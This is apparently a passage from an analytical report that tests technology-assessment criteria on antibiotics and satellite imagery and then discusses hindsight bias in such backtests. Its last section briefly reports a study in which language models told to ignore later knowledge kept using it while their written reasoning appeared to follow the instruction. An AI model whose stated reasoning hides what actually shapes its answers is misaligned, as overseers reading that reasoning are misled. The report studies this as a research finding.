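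Antibiotics meet the criterion of asymmetric use, though this takes more thought to judge because a cured soldier can go back to fighting, whatever the fighting is for. Penicillin resembles the bulletproof vest in this respect. But infections also killed civilians in every country, in peace and war. Shlaes and Bradford (2018), in *Antibiotics—From There to Where?*, estimate that about 30% of patients with the most notorious form of pneumonia died of it before antibiotics. If every army had penicillin, the military advantages would roughly cancel out, but patients would still benefit.

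The answer on scaling depends on how the assessor defines the technology. If it is penicillin alone, "no" is reasonable. Resistant strains already existed, Fleming expected people to underdose themselves once shops sold the drug, and making more penicillin wouldn't help against bacteria that can destroy it. If the technology is antibiotics as a group, defenders can also invest in new drugs. Fleming thought chemists might produce better versions of penicillin, and he expected the newly discovered antibiotic streptomycin to enter medical practice. Florey (1945), in his own lecture, *Penicillin*, spoke of "great activity" in the search for other antibiotics. Nobody could know whether this search would keep ahead of resistance, so the answer for the group is "unclear".

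| Question | Antibiotics as a group | Penicillin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct action | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetric use | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling | Unclear | No |
| Distribution | No | No |
| Predictability | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict in both runs | Defensive | No verdict |

The case is about antibiotics, so the verdict that counts is "defensive". But an assessor who chose a narrower name for the technology would reach no verdict from the same evidence, which is a concern.

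### How bacteria become resistant

Resistance develops in four steps, and biologists recognised the importance of the last one only after 1945:

1. Bacteria vary. They make occasional errors when they copy their DNA, and a few of these errors happen to help a bacterium survive a drug. Some bacteria also carried useful genes already, because moulds were making penicillin long before people were.
2. The drug selects the survivors. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, of which ten can withstand the dose. The drug kills the rest. If the patient's immune system doesn't finish off the ten, they need only 27 doublings to exceed a billion again, and this time nearly all of them are resistant.
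3. The survivors spread to other people, as they did from Mr X to his wife.
4. Resistant bacteria pass their genes to others, sometimes of a different species. The genes often sit on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another. A single plasmid may carry resistance to several drugs, so using one drug can spread resistance to the rest.

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, leaving those that could already survive it with less competition. Fleming said that underdosing would "educate" microbes, but resistance can spread this way without any individual bacterium changing.

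His advice to use enough was also incomplete. A full dose may clear the infection in a patient's throat, but it also reaches the harmless bacteria in the gut and on the skin, where it favours any that are resistant. Those can later cause an infection or pass on their resistance genes. This matters for the scaling question because even correct use breeds some resistance, so good prescribing can only slow the loss of an antibiotic.

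### Curing patients now or later

Using antibiotics makes them less effective. They differ in this from a wall, which doesn't get weaker each time it keeps somebody out, and from software repairs in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where a repaired flaw stays repaired.

Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose a new antibiotic cures every infection at first, and each million courses makes it useless against another 1% of infections. A country has a million serious infections a year. If doctors treat only those, the drug still works on 91% of infections in the tenth year and cures about 9.6 million people over the decade. If people also take four million courses a year for colds, which are caused by viruses and which antibiotics cannot cure, the drug works on only 55% of infections in the tenth year and cures about 7.8 million people. Taking it for colds therefore results in about 1.8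 million fewer cures, though withholding the drug entirely to preserve it would mean no cures at all.

The harm from a wasted course of antibiotics usually falls on someone else, as it does on Mrs X, who dies. Farmers have a similar incentive to overuse antibiotics. In 1951 American regulators approved penicillin for animals after studies found that it made livestock grow faster, according to *Factors Contributing to the Evolution of mecA-Mediated β-lactam Resistance in Staphylococci*. An assessor in 1945 who considered only human patients would have missed this use.

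For a while, new drugs made up for the losses to resistance. *Bacterial Natural Product Drug Discovery for New Antibiotics* counts more than 20 classes that reached the market between the 1940s and 1962, and describes an "arms race" in which discovery kept pace with resistance. No new class reached the market between 1962 and 2000. The 1945 answer of "unclear" was therefore right in a way for both periods, since investment restored the advantage for nearly two decades and then no longer did.

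Part of the problem is commercial. Shlaes and Bradford call the antibiotic market broken. Doctors sensibly keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that it will still work when other drugs fail. Its maker therefore sells very little of it, however valuable it is to have available.

### Scoring the first ten years

American deaths from infection fell quickly once doctors had effective drugs. Gordon's *Mortality in the United States, 1900-1950* gives a median death rate from influenza and pneumonia of 104.2 per 100,000 people for the years just before sulfa drugs. The rate was 80.4 in 1938 and 31.3 in 1950. About a third of this fall had happened by 1938, years before penicillin was available, and sulfa drugs probably caused much of that early decline. In 1953, Gordon was unsure how long the improvement would last.

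Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999), in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States*, found that the death rate from infectious diseases as a whole fell by 8.2% a year from 1938 to 1952, as antibiotics came into use. *Draining the swamp*, an essay on what defeated infectious disease, compares this with 2.8% a year before that period and 2.3% a year after it. The essay attributes much of the earlier decline to clean water, sewers, safer milk and better hygiene. It cites an estimate that water filtration and chlorination accounted for nearly half the fall in overall mortality between 1900 and 1936. Antibiotics were extremely effective, but much of the fall in deaths from infectious disease came before them.

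These rates give a rough estimate of the effect of a ten-year delay. Suppose infections kill 100,000 people in a country in the year before effective drugs appear. If deaths then fall by 8.2% a year instead of 2.8%, about 215,000 fewer people die over the next ten years. This estimate overstates the drugs' effect because it attributes the whole difference to antibiotics and sulfa drugs, when other things improved in those years too. But even half that number would be a very large benefit from getting the drugs ten years sooner.

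At ten years, antibiotics score "better" on direct harm. Attacker-defender cost is an awkward criterion for bacteria, which don't spend money, but the difficulty of curing an infection can stand in for it. Jain notes that penicillin cut the death rate from staphylococcal blood poisoning from four in five patients to one in five, so antibiotics score "better" here too. They also score "better" on whole-system risk, because resistance was still a small problem compared with the lives saved.

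### Eighty years later

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, The Lancet, 2024) provides the best global estimate of deaths from antibiotic resistance. It attributes 1.14 million deaths to resistance in 2021 and forecasts 1.91 million a year by 2050. A larger figure, 4.71 million deaths in 2021, counts everyone whose fatal infection was resistant, including people who might have died anyway.

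The smaller figure, 1.14 million deaths, compares the real world with one where the same people caught the same infections but the drugs worked. Most of those people would presumably also have died in a world without antibiotics. The deaths therefore measure how much protection has been lost, and can't be subtracted from the lives saved as if antibiotics had caused them.

Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. Naghavi and colleagues attribute the fall among children to the prevention of infections, so a society can reduce these deaths even if new drugs do not keep pace with resistance.

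The World Health Organization's figures count infections rather than deaths. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections was resistant in 2023, and one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean. More than 40% of *E. coli* worldwide resists the first-choice drugs for the bloodstream infections it causes. These figures are uncertain because 48% of countries sent no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked reliable systems. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) repeats the one-in-six figure and adds that 173 countries now have a plan against resistance, but only 22% report that theirs is both funded and fully implemented.

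Direct harm still scores "better" at 80 years, because most infections still respond to treatment. Cost scores "cannot tell". If antibiotics had arrived ten years later, resistance would probably have started later too, and doctors today might have drugs that face less resistance. But they might also have fewer drugs, because the research that produced the later classes would have started late.

Whole-system risk depends on the same comparison. The Lancet forecast implies that annual deaths from resistance will rise by about 27,000 each year, so a world ten years behind in using antibiotics might have about 270,000 fewer such deaths a year. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the growth comes from ageing populations. The delay would also have meant ten years of lost cures in every country that adopted the drugs, and operations that surgeons could not have performed safely.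 "Better" seems right, though this is less certain than the rating at ten years.

### Whether a germ makes the test too easy

Antibiotics can look like the criteria's clearest success. An assessor using only the evidence of 1945 would have called them defensive, and that judgement was right about direct harm and whole-system risk at both dates. Fleming had also identified their main weakness, whereas Diffie and Hellman gave no hint of ransomware.

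However, getting this case right is only weak evidence for the rule, because people in 1945 could reach the same verdict without the five questions. A wartime advertisement in the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic* already called penicillin "a weapon that saves lives", and most doctors would have agreed.

For ordinary infections, the question about asymmetric use is also easier to answer than it was for encryption, where it was the hardest one, because a streptococcus cannot use penicillin the way an extortionist can use encryption. Human planning is not wholly absent from the case, since states have had military interests in antibiotic resistance.

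The second view seems closer to the truth for every question except scaling, where the case was hard and the rule didn't handle it very well. The rule let antibiotics pass with a verdict of "unclear". A funder who saw only the word "defensive" would have been right to speed up penicillin, but would have had no reason to pay for its replacements or for limits on its use. A better rule might attach a condition to an "unclear" verdict, such as a plan for renewing the defence as it weakens.

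Even this lesson may transfer badly to human opponents. Bacteria mostly adapt to drugs that people are using, so an antibiotic held in reserve can stay effective for years. A human attacker who reads about a new defence can start looking for a way around it before anyone has installed it. But unlike bacteria, human attackers sometimes give up when an attack takes too many resources, or agree to stop.

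## Satellite imagery: the same picture reassures and targets

Rivals find it easier to limit their weapons if each can check what the other has built. Since the 1960s, governments have used satellites to do this without asking permission. But an officer can also use the same photographs to locate a missile base he wants to destroy.

### Detail and speed

The resolution of an image is roughly the size of the smallest thing it shows. At a resolution of one metre, each dot in a digital image covers one square metre of ground. A car fills about eight dots, so an analyst can see that something is on the road. At ten metres, the car fills less than a tenth of a dot and can't be seen, although a runway is still obvious. At 30 centimetres, the car fills about 90 dots, and the analyst may be able to tell what kind of vehicle it is.

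Revisit time is how long an observer must wait before a satellite can photograph the same place again. Even a long revisit time can be enough to detect a missile silo being built. Suppose a silo takes a year to build, a satellite passes once a month, and cloud hides the site half the time. The chance of missing the work on all 12 passes is (1/2)^12, or 1 in 4,096.

A missile on a lorry is much harder to follow. If the lorry can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction, an hour after the photograph it could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. After a day the circle is 576 times larger, because its area grows with the square of the time. For an attacker, the relevant delay runs from the photograph to the weapon's arrival, including the time it takes to send and study the image.

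Companies are cutting that delay. *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (Werner, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the American firm Vantor photographed the building where its staff were meeting and delivered an image at 30-centimetre resolution 13 minutes later. In that time the lorry's circle grows to only about 370 square kilometres.

An inspector looking for new silos can work with satellite pictures that arrive slowly. Speed also hardly matters for locating a building, since last month's photograph still shows where it is. An attacker hunting lorries needs pictures quickly, because the lorries may have moved.

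### What CORONA found

In 1957, American officials began to fear that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, according to the CIA (1975). The Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile that August and launched the first two satellites soon afterwards. People called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap".

In August 1960 an American aircraft caught a capsule of film falling from a secret satellite called CORONA. The first camera could not show anything smaller than about 40 feet across. NRO's *CORONA*, a history from the agency that runs American spy satellites, gives the final camera's resolution as five to seven feet. The photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers.

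This result was reassuring because the Soviets had few missiles. Pictures of 200 missiles would have caused a panic. But a small force at known sites is also a tempting target. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen worked on a plan for an American surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear force. President Kennedy never ordered such an attack, but the plan made more sense against a few launchers than it would have against hundreds.

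The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, describes how later satellites located launch sites, factories, shipyards, naval bases and radars, and how analysts counted the launchers at each site. Arms inspectors and bomber crews would both want this information.

The use of satellite imagery for arms inspection became part of international law in 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on missile defences and an accompanying agreement on offensive missiles. In both, they agreed to check each other's compliance by "national technical means of verification", which in practice largely meant satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Soviet leaders had long resisted letting in foreign inspectors, so it is hard to see how either government could have trusted the limits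 without satellites.

The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. Satellite photographs can show a silo or a large radar, but not how many warheads a missile carries. The 1972 agreement limited launchers and didn't limit warheads, and both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile.

### The answers at the end of 1960

The harm here is a nuclear attack that a government launches by surprise or because it misjudges its rival's forces. CORONA fails the criterion of direct action because, like a smoke alarm, it prevents harm only if people act on it. Somebody has to interpret the photograph correctly, and a president has to believe the interpretation and respond sensibly.

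On asymmetric use, the answer is "about equal". In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other take photographs from the air, to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected this as a plan for spying. Both men had a point. Scaling is unclear, because more satellites would reveal more, but the other side could also spend more on hiding.

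The imagery did not meet the distribution criterion. Only a small group could see the film, and in October 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, wrote to the White House about how many more people to clear.

Predictability is harder to judge, but the satellite does not meet this criterion. It had a narrow purpose, and anyone could predict that a better camera would show more missile sites. But any effect on the risk of war would come through several steps, depending on what the film showed and what leaders did about it.

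### The answers in March 1994

In the late 1980s, the best satellite pictures ordinary customers could buy had a resolution of ten metres and came from SPOT, a French satellite. A 1992 American law and a 1994 presidential directive together allowed private firms to launch satellites with a resolution of one metre or better, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*.

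The directive, the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994), is unusually useful for a backtest because the memos that persuaded President Clinton to sign it survive with it. In one, Samuel Berger, the deputy national security adviser, explained that the government had previously refused to export satellites that could help other countries build "spy-like" systems. It had also not encouraged American firms to sell sharp images. Berger gave several reasons for changing course:

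- Farmers, city planners, map makers, news organisations and oil companies all wanted the images, and the Commerce Department thought the industry could be worth $5 billion to $15 billion by the turn of the century.
- Russia, France, China and Japan already had space industries of their own, and Israel, India, South Africa, Canada and South Korea were on their way to building one.
- As the technology spread, fewer of the government's own methods were worth keeping secret.

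Officials still worried about what an enemy might do with the pictures. Under the directive, a company had to keep a record of everything it had asked its satellites to photograph in the past year and send its data in a form the American government could read. The Secretary of Commerce could order it to stop collecting or selling images when national security or foreign policy was at risk, a power that became known as "shutter control". Satellites for export with significant military use had to meet a similar condition, so that the United States could deny the data to an adversary in a crisis.

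The State and Defense departments objected before the White House settled the final text. One late change allowed cabinet secretaries to appeal to the president if they disagreed about shutting off a satellite.

An assessor reading these documents would again answer no on direct action and "about equal" on asymmetric use. Someone in the Pentagon might have said that the images were more useful for harm than for protection. In 1991 the American-led coalition moved a large force west across the desert before attacking Iraqi troops, and Iraq had no satellite that could have revealed the move. But a general can use the same pictures to see an invasion coming, and the directive was meant to keep that benefit while limiting the danger.

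The answer on distribution is unusually certain because the rules already gave the government the power to cut off customers. Satellite imagery fails the predictability criterion more clearly than it did in 1960, because a product for farmers, journalists and foreign governments has no narrow purpose.

| Question | End of 1960, spy satellites | March 1994, commercial images |
|---|---|---|
| Direct action | No | No |
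| Asymmetric use | About equal | About equal |
| Scaling | Unclear | Unclear |
| Distribution | No | No |
| Predictability | No | No |
| Verdict in both runs | No verdict | No verdict |

The two columns are identical, even though a secret camera controlled by one government is very different from a company selling pictures to anybody. This is a serious weakness in the questions, because the permitted answers are too coarse to show the difference.

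### Finding weapons that should stay hidden

The most worrying argument about sensing is that it could expose the nuclear weapons a country keeps for retaliation. Governments have protected these weapons by hardening, such as putting missiles in concrete silos, and by concealment, such as putting them on lorries or submarines. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making both much less reliable. In the abstract of a talk at King's College London, Lieber wrote that accurate weapons can destroy a silo and better remote sensing can find what a government has hidden.

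Lieber also studied railways and tanks, and his conclusions there allowed for exceptions. Remote sensing includes more than satellite photographs, so CORONA's successors are only part of the change he and Press describe.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *Correspondence* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. If the submarines are safe, a country that has them can retaliate no matter how well its enemy can see what is on land.

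Optimists also reply, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. Suppose a country has 20 mobile missiles, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 20 with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. The attacker would therefore have an 88% chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion in return, a risk few leaders would accept. If better sensing raises the chance for each missile to 99%, the probability of destroying all 20 rises to about 82%.

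So the optimists are right at 90%, but their argument is much weaker at 99%, and outsiders don't know which number is closer for any real country. The defender's fear matters too. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, reports that observers who doubt deterrence is still stable think smaller nuclear states have a reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose the ability to fire. A leader might do this even if the enemy's sensors are much worse than he believes.

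Together, the replies narrow the argument to countries with small, mostly land-based arsenals. Lieber and Press conclude from it that the United States should get better at destroying other countries' nuclear weapons and avoid cutting its own arsenal. This advice is more doubtful than the argument, because following it might help the United States win a war but would also give a frightened opponent more reason to shoot first, much as a missile shield might.

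### Ukraine, Iran and the off switch

By the 2020s, commercial satellite images were sharp and frequent enough to matter in a war. News organisations published pictures of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine before the invasion of February 2022. The images kept Russia from massing its army unobserved, but they didn't prevent the invasion.

Access to satellite images can also end quickly. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) recounts that in March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid, the United States temporarily cut Ukraine off from images the American government had bought. The images were unclassified and came from private firms, but Ukraine received them through a government service. Ukraine itself wanted some images withheld because Russia could use them, and in May 2024 it had announced an agreement with satellite companies to limit images of its territory.

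The largest restrictions so far came in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the world's land once a day. On 6 March it began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days, and it soon extended the delay to two weeks. In April it began withholding images of the region indefinitely, with exceptions made case by case. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026), a Reuters report, said that the American government had asked all providers to do this. Vantor, another provider, said that nobody had contacted it, but it was applying its own limits.

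The stated aim was to stop Iran from using the pictures to attack American troops and their allies. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, but the delays began within a week, so this doesn't prove that an open feed would have been harmless. Iran also had other sources, including a Chinese-built satellite it acquired in 2024, and several news outlets reported that it received targeting data from Russia and images from China.

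The restrictions seem to have hurt the public more than the Iranian armed forces. Early images had helped reporters show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this. In May the Washington Post counted damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Kelevitch (2026) points out in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the Post's reporters worked from 128 pictures that Iranian media had published, and checked 109 of them against images from a European civilian satellite.

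Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that an indefinite ban was hard to justify. He is probably right about ships and aircraft, which move. A radar station or a barracks will usually be in the same place two weeks later, though a delay would still stop an attacker from quickly checking whether he had hit it. A delay would matter little to a treaty inspector counting silos, but it would hurt reporters, who most need pictures in the first one to three days after a strike, while the facts are in dispute.

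Restrictions eased and then returned, or never fully went away. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images. Later that month, Voice of Vienna (2026) reported that the European Union had agreed to delay its images of the Gulf by 24 hours at America's request. The image reseller Apollo Mapping reported in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that by October the areas where firms could not deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly.

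In November the European Union again restricted its images of the Middle East, AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reported. At the end of the month, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) described Planet's restrictions on images, which also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use the pictures to assess harm to civilians.

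The American government managed all this without formally invoking shutter control, a power it has never used, according to CJR. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could take sharp pictures of Afghanistan. In 2026 firms were reluctant to refuse the government's requests because it is their main customer. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives has now asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the American office for space commerce, responded that China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

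Berger's memo had described much the same problem in 1994, and the directive told the State Department to explore joint limits with foreign suppliers. The European delay shows that such limits can work with allies, but they are much less likely to work with China or Russia.

Some countries are responding by buying satellites. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that can take images through cloud and at night, at a resolution of 25 centimetres, and the United States can't switch them off. But Kelevitch notes that the Emirates built them with a Finnish company, which is subject to European export rules. Pakistan's satellites were launched on Chinese rockets. A country that buys satellites is more independent than one that buys pictures, but it still depends on other countries.

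### Scoring the two decisions

Nobody has launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, by surprise or by mistake, so the score for direct harm is "cannot tell" for both decisions. Spy satellites clearly reduced ignorance about how many missiles the other side had, which was one cause of such mistakes.

On whole-system risk, CORONA scores "better" after 12 years. If both superpowers had gone without such satellites until 1970, American planners would probably have overestimated Soviet forces for longer and so built more missiles. The 1972 agreements would have been very hard to reach. This score assumes that the agreements made war less likely, and it must be weighed against the danger that planners would use the photographs for a first strike. In October 1961 an American official announced how much stronger the United States was than the Soviet Union, and the humiliation may have been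 one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba a year later.

By 2026 the score for spy satellites is "cannot tell". They still reassure governments about what their rivals are building, but if Lieber and Press are even partly right, they also help to endanger the weapons that small nuclear states rely on. The score for attacker-defender cost has also worsened for some countries since 1972. "No shift" was reasonable then, because each superpower had responded to being watched by putting missiles in silos and submarines. Today the score is "worse" for a country that has to hide its missiles on land, and still "no shift" for one with safe submarines.

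Commercial satellite imagery scores "no shift" on cost and whole-system risk after ten years. The Congressional Research Service found in the early 2000s that the industry was growing but had not turned a profit or met its supporters' hopes. A ten-year American delay might have made little difference anyway, because so many other countries were entering the business.

After 32 years, the score on cost depends on the kind of attack. Satellite pictures make a surprise invasion harder to prepare, because anyone who buys them can see the army gather, so the score there is "better". They also make it easier for a country to hit a distant base with missiles or drones, so the score for that is "worse". Both effects are large, and the score on whole-system risk is "cannot tell".

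The rule sensibly abstained at both dates, given these scores. But the abstentions obscure the most useful lesson of the case, that the right answer on asymmetric use can change even when the camera does the same job. In 1972, an assessor could have argued for "yes" because two governments had the pictures and their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy most silos reliably. Now that the pictures are on general sale within minutes, and cheap drones and accurate missiles can strike what they show, "yes" is much harder to defend.

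An assessor in 1960 couldn't have known about those drones, but could have listed the kinds of weapons that would make reassuring pictures dangerous and asked for a reassessment when somebody built them. The assessor could also have judged different versions of the product separately. A public archive that releases pictures after a month gives treaty inspectors nearly everything they need but is of little use to somebody chasing a lorry, whereas a live feed helps both.

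## Hindsight, and what people judged before the outcome was known

In all four cases, anyone who answers the five questions today already knows how the technology turned out. Now that cheap drones exist, for example, we may overestimate how easily somebody in 1960 could have listed the weapons that would make satellite pictures dangerous. Psychologists have measured how much such knowledge changes people's judgements. Records of judgements that people made before they could know the outcome also give some idea of how well foresight works.

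### The war in Nepal

The best-known experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), which reprints a psychology paper from 1975. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar war. The passage described how the British in India set out in November 1814 to stop raids by the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited them, and the British officers learned caution only after several defeats. The passage stopped before the end of the war, and the students then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been.

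One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true, so three of those groups read a false ending. These are the average answers from 100 English-speaking students, 20 in each group:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
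| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but students who were told a false ending also judged that ending more likely. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and with other stories, about a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. Being told an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons like the four in the table, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its estimated odds.

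The ending students read also changed which facts seemed important to them. They rated each fact's relevance from 1 to 7. The average rating for the officers' hard-earned caution was 5.78 among students who read that the British had won, 4.28 among those who read no ending, and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

Some of this might be reasonable. A judge who knows that the Gurkhas won two of four similar wars, and then learns that they won a fifth, can sensibly raise the estimate to three in five. But a backtest needs the estimate the judge would have made without the news. In another experiment, 80 students read the endings and tried to answer as if they hadn't. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the ending had answered, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

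Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of the hindsight effect, or can't undo it. The evidence for this comes from all the stories combined. In the Gurkha war story alone, students who tried to ignore a reported British victory put its probability at 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from students who had never read of one. Fischhoff attributed the weaker result for that story to chance.

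FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate the paper. One succeeded in 2021, and two failed in 2024 and 2025. The successful one is the most relevant to a backtest because it repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome, with 890 participants. It found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 73% of people who know an outcome would rate its likelihood above the average rating from people who don't, which is close to what Fischhoff found in his first experiment. The two failures are a stronger reason to doubt the size of the effect than its existence, since researchers have found it in many other settings over fifty years.

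An effect of this size could change a verdict. Suppose someone in 1976 would have given public-key cryptography a 45% chance of protecting people more than it harmed them, and so would have answered "about equal". Doubling the odds raises that chance to 62%. The same person today might answer "yes" and believe they were using only the evidence from 1976.

### Where the ending gets in

Knowledge of outcomes can affect a backtest when people write the criteria, when they answer the questions and when they grade the results.

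Antibiotics show how hindsight can bias the choice of criteria. The verdict rule accepts either "yes" or "unclear" on scaling. If it required a "yes", antibiotics would have received no verdict in 1945. Anyone designing a rule today would find that embarrassing, because they know how many lives antibiotics saved. Someone who had never heard of antibiotics might have found the argument for a lenient rule less persuasive.

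People also base rules on history they remember badly. *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* (2017), a paper on how technology assessors use history, discusses an oversimplified story that nanotechnology researchers told about the public's rejection of genetically modified organisms. They drew lessons from it to avoid the same rejection. The resulting policies were contradictory, with calls for studies of ethics and society while researchers treated outsiders as opponents and refused to discuss possible risks.

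Public-key cryptography shows how knowing the outcome can affect the answers. The National Research Council's 1996 report describes a finance chief who froze an insurance company with a secret password. To a reader who knows about ransomware, this is one of the report's most striking passages, but most readers in 1996 would probably have passed over it. Like the British officers' caution, the story seems important because of what happened later.

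Satellite imagery is hard to grade in hindsight. CORONA scored "better" on whole-system risk after 12 years, although its photographs had also made an American surprise attack look more practical. Graders now know that President Kennedy never ordered that attack, so the danger is easy to dismiss. Suppose a fair estimate in 1961 was a 2% chance of a war that would kill 100 million people. A grader who counts only what happened would leave out that expected loss of 2 million lives.

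### What the remedies can fix

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do very little to reduce it. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski in which people judged whether a city should have paid somebody to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood and were told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

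A more promising remedy is a dated source pack, a set of documents from before the decision date on which assessors must base every answer. This would prevent some mistakes. In *Hindsight*, Fischhoff (1974) describes a student who read that the Gurkhas had won and justified her high estimate of their chances by saying that the British also lost the War of 1812. But British troops burned Washington in that war, and Fischhoff says they gave up only because of events in Europe. With a source pack, she would have had to find her reason in the documents.

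But the passage about the Gurkhas was already a small source pack, with no information from after the events it described, and the students' judgements still shifted. Someone also has to choose the documents, and a person who knows about resistant bacteria might include Fleming's warning and leave out ten optimistic lectures. Choosing them by a fixed rule would be better, such as taking every article on the subject from three named journals in a given year.

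Documents from the time can also be too optimistic. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, said that engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike-X, the American missile defence. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the system that came out of this work opened at one site in 1975 and shut within months, because it cost too much and people doubted that it could stop a large attack. An assessor who relied on the official record of 1966 to avoid hindsight would have been too optimistic about the system. The pack should therefore include documents by critics and by people who had nothing to gain from the technology.

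Fischhoff also suggested giving the problem to people who really don't know the outcome. His example was an Oregon prison warden who in 1974 let a murderer named Carl Bowles out on an overnight pass. Bowles had been a model prisoner, but he ran away. A newspaper then declared that Bowles's record showed he could not be trusted. Fischhoff proposed disguising the case and sending it to other wardens. If they would also have issued the pass, the warden would deserve more sympathy.

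Disguising a famous technology is much harder. Most people would recognise a mould that kills staphylococci. If the description says only that a product kills small parasites and spares their host, the coder (the person answering the questions) has too little detail to judge whether it works. Fischhoff chose stories familiar enough for students to reason about and obscure enough that they wouldn't know the ending. Antibiotics and the internet are too well known for that. The method would suit a forgotten pesticide or lock. The organiser could ask coders afterwards to guess the technology's name, and set aside answers from anyone who got it right.

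Obscure technologies would also allow an experiment. The organiser could tell half the coders that an invention succeeded and the other half that it failed, and ask them all to ignore what they were told. The difference between the two groups' answers would show graders how large the bias was.

Fixing the questions in advance stops an assessor from changing a question when its answer becomes awkward, but it can't remove what the person who wrote them already knew. If somebody fixes the questions in 2026 and then applies them to penicillin, the questions are written before the answers but 81 years after the decision date.

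A second coder working independently helps identify vague questions. If one coder answers "yes" on asymmetric use and the other answers "about equal", either the question needs a better definition or the evidence doesn't settle it. Agreement is less informative, because both coders know how the technology turned out and that knowledge probably biases them in the same direction.

Fischhoff had some easier suggestions for people working alone. One is to invent other endings and see how believable they are. For penicillin, an assessor could write a page in which resistance made the drug useless by 1955, using only evidence from 1945. If the page is easy to write, the assessor should be less confident. Another suggestion is to assume that one knows less than one thinks. A crude way to do this would be to halve the odds of every conclusion that matches history, which would bring the 62% for cryptography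 back to 45%. Nobody knows the right discount for questions about technology, so it is best to check whether applying one changes the verdict.

### Language models that stop at a date

A language model trained only on text from before the decision date could code a historical case with no information about its outcome. Ordinary models' training text includes many accounts of ransomware and resistant bacteria. Telling such a model to ignore everything after a certain date would be easier, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that this doesn't work. The models kept an advantage on questions about events that had happened before their training ended, even when their written reasoning seemed to follow the instruction, so an assessor reading that reasoning would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

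Asking for old-fashioned language doesn't help much either. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave a modern model examples of period prose and found that its output still didn't match the period's style. Further training produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can completely remove a model's hindsight. They add that historians have the same difficulty, since nobody who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 can forget the war that followed.

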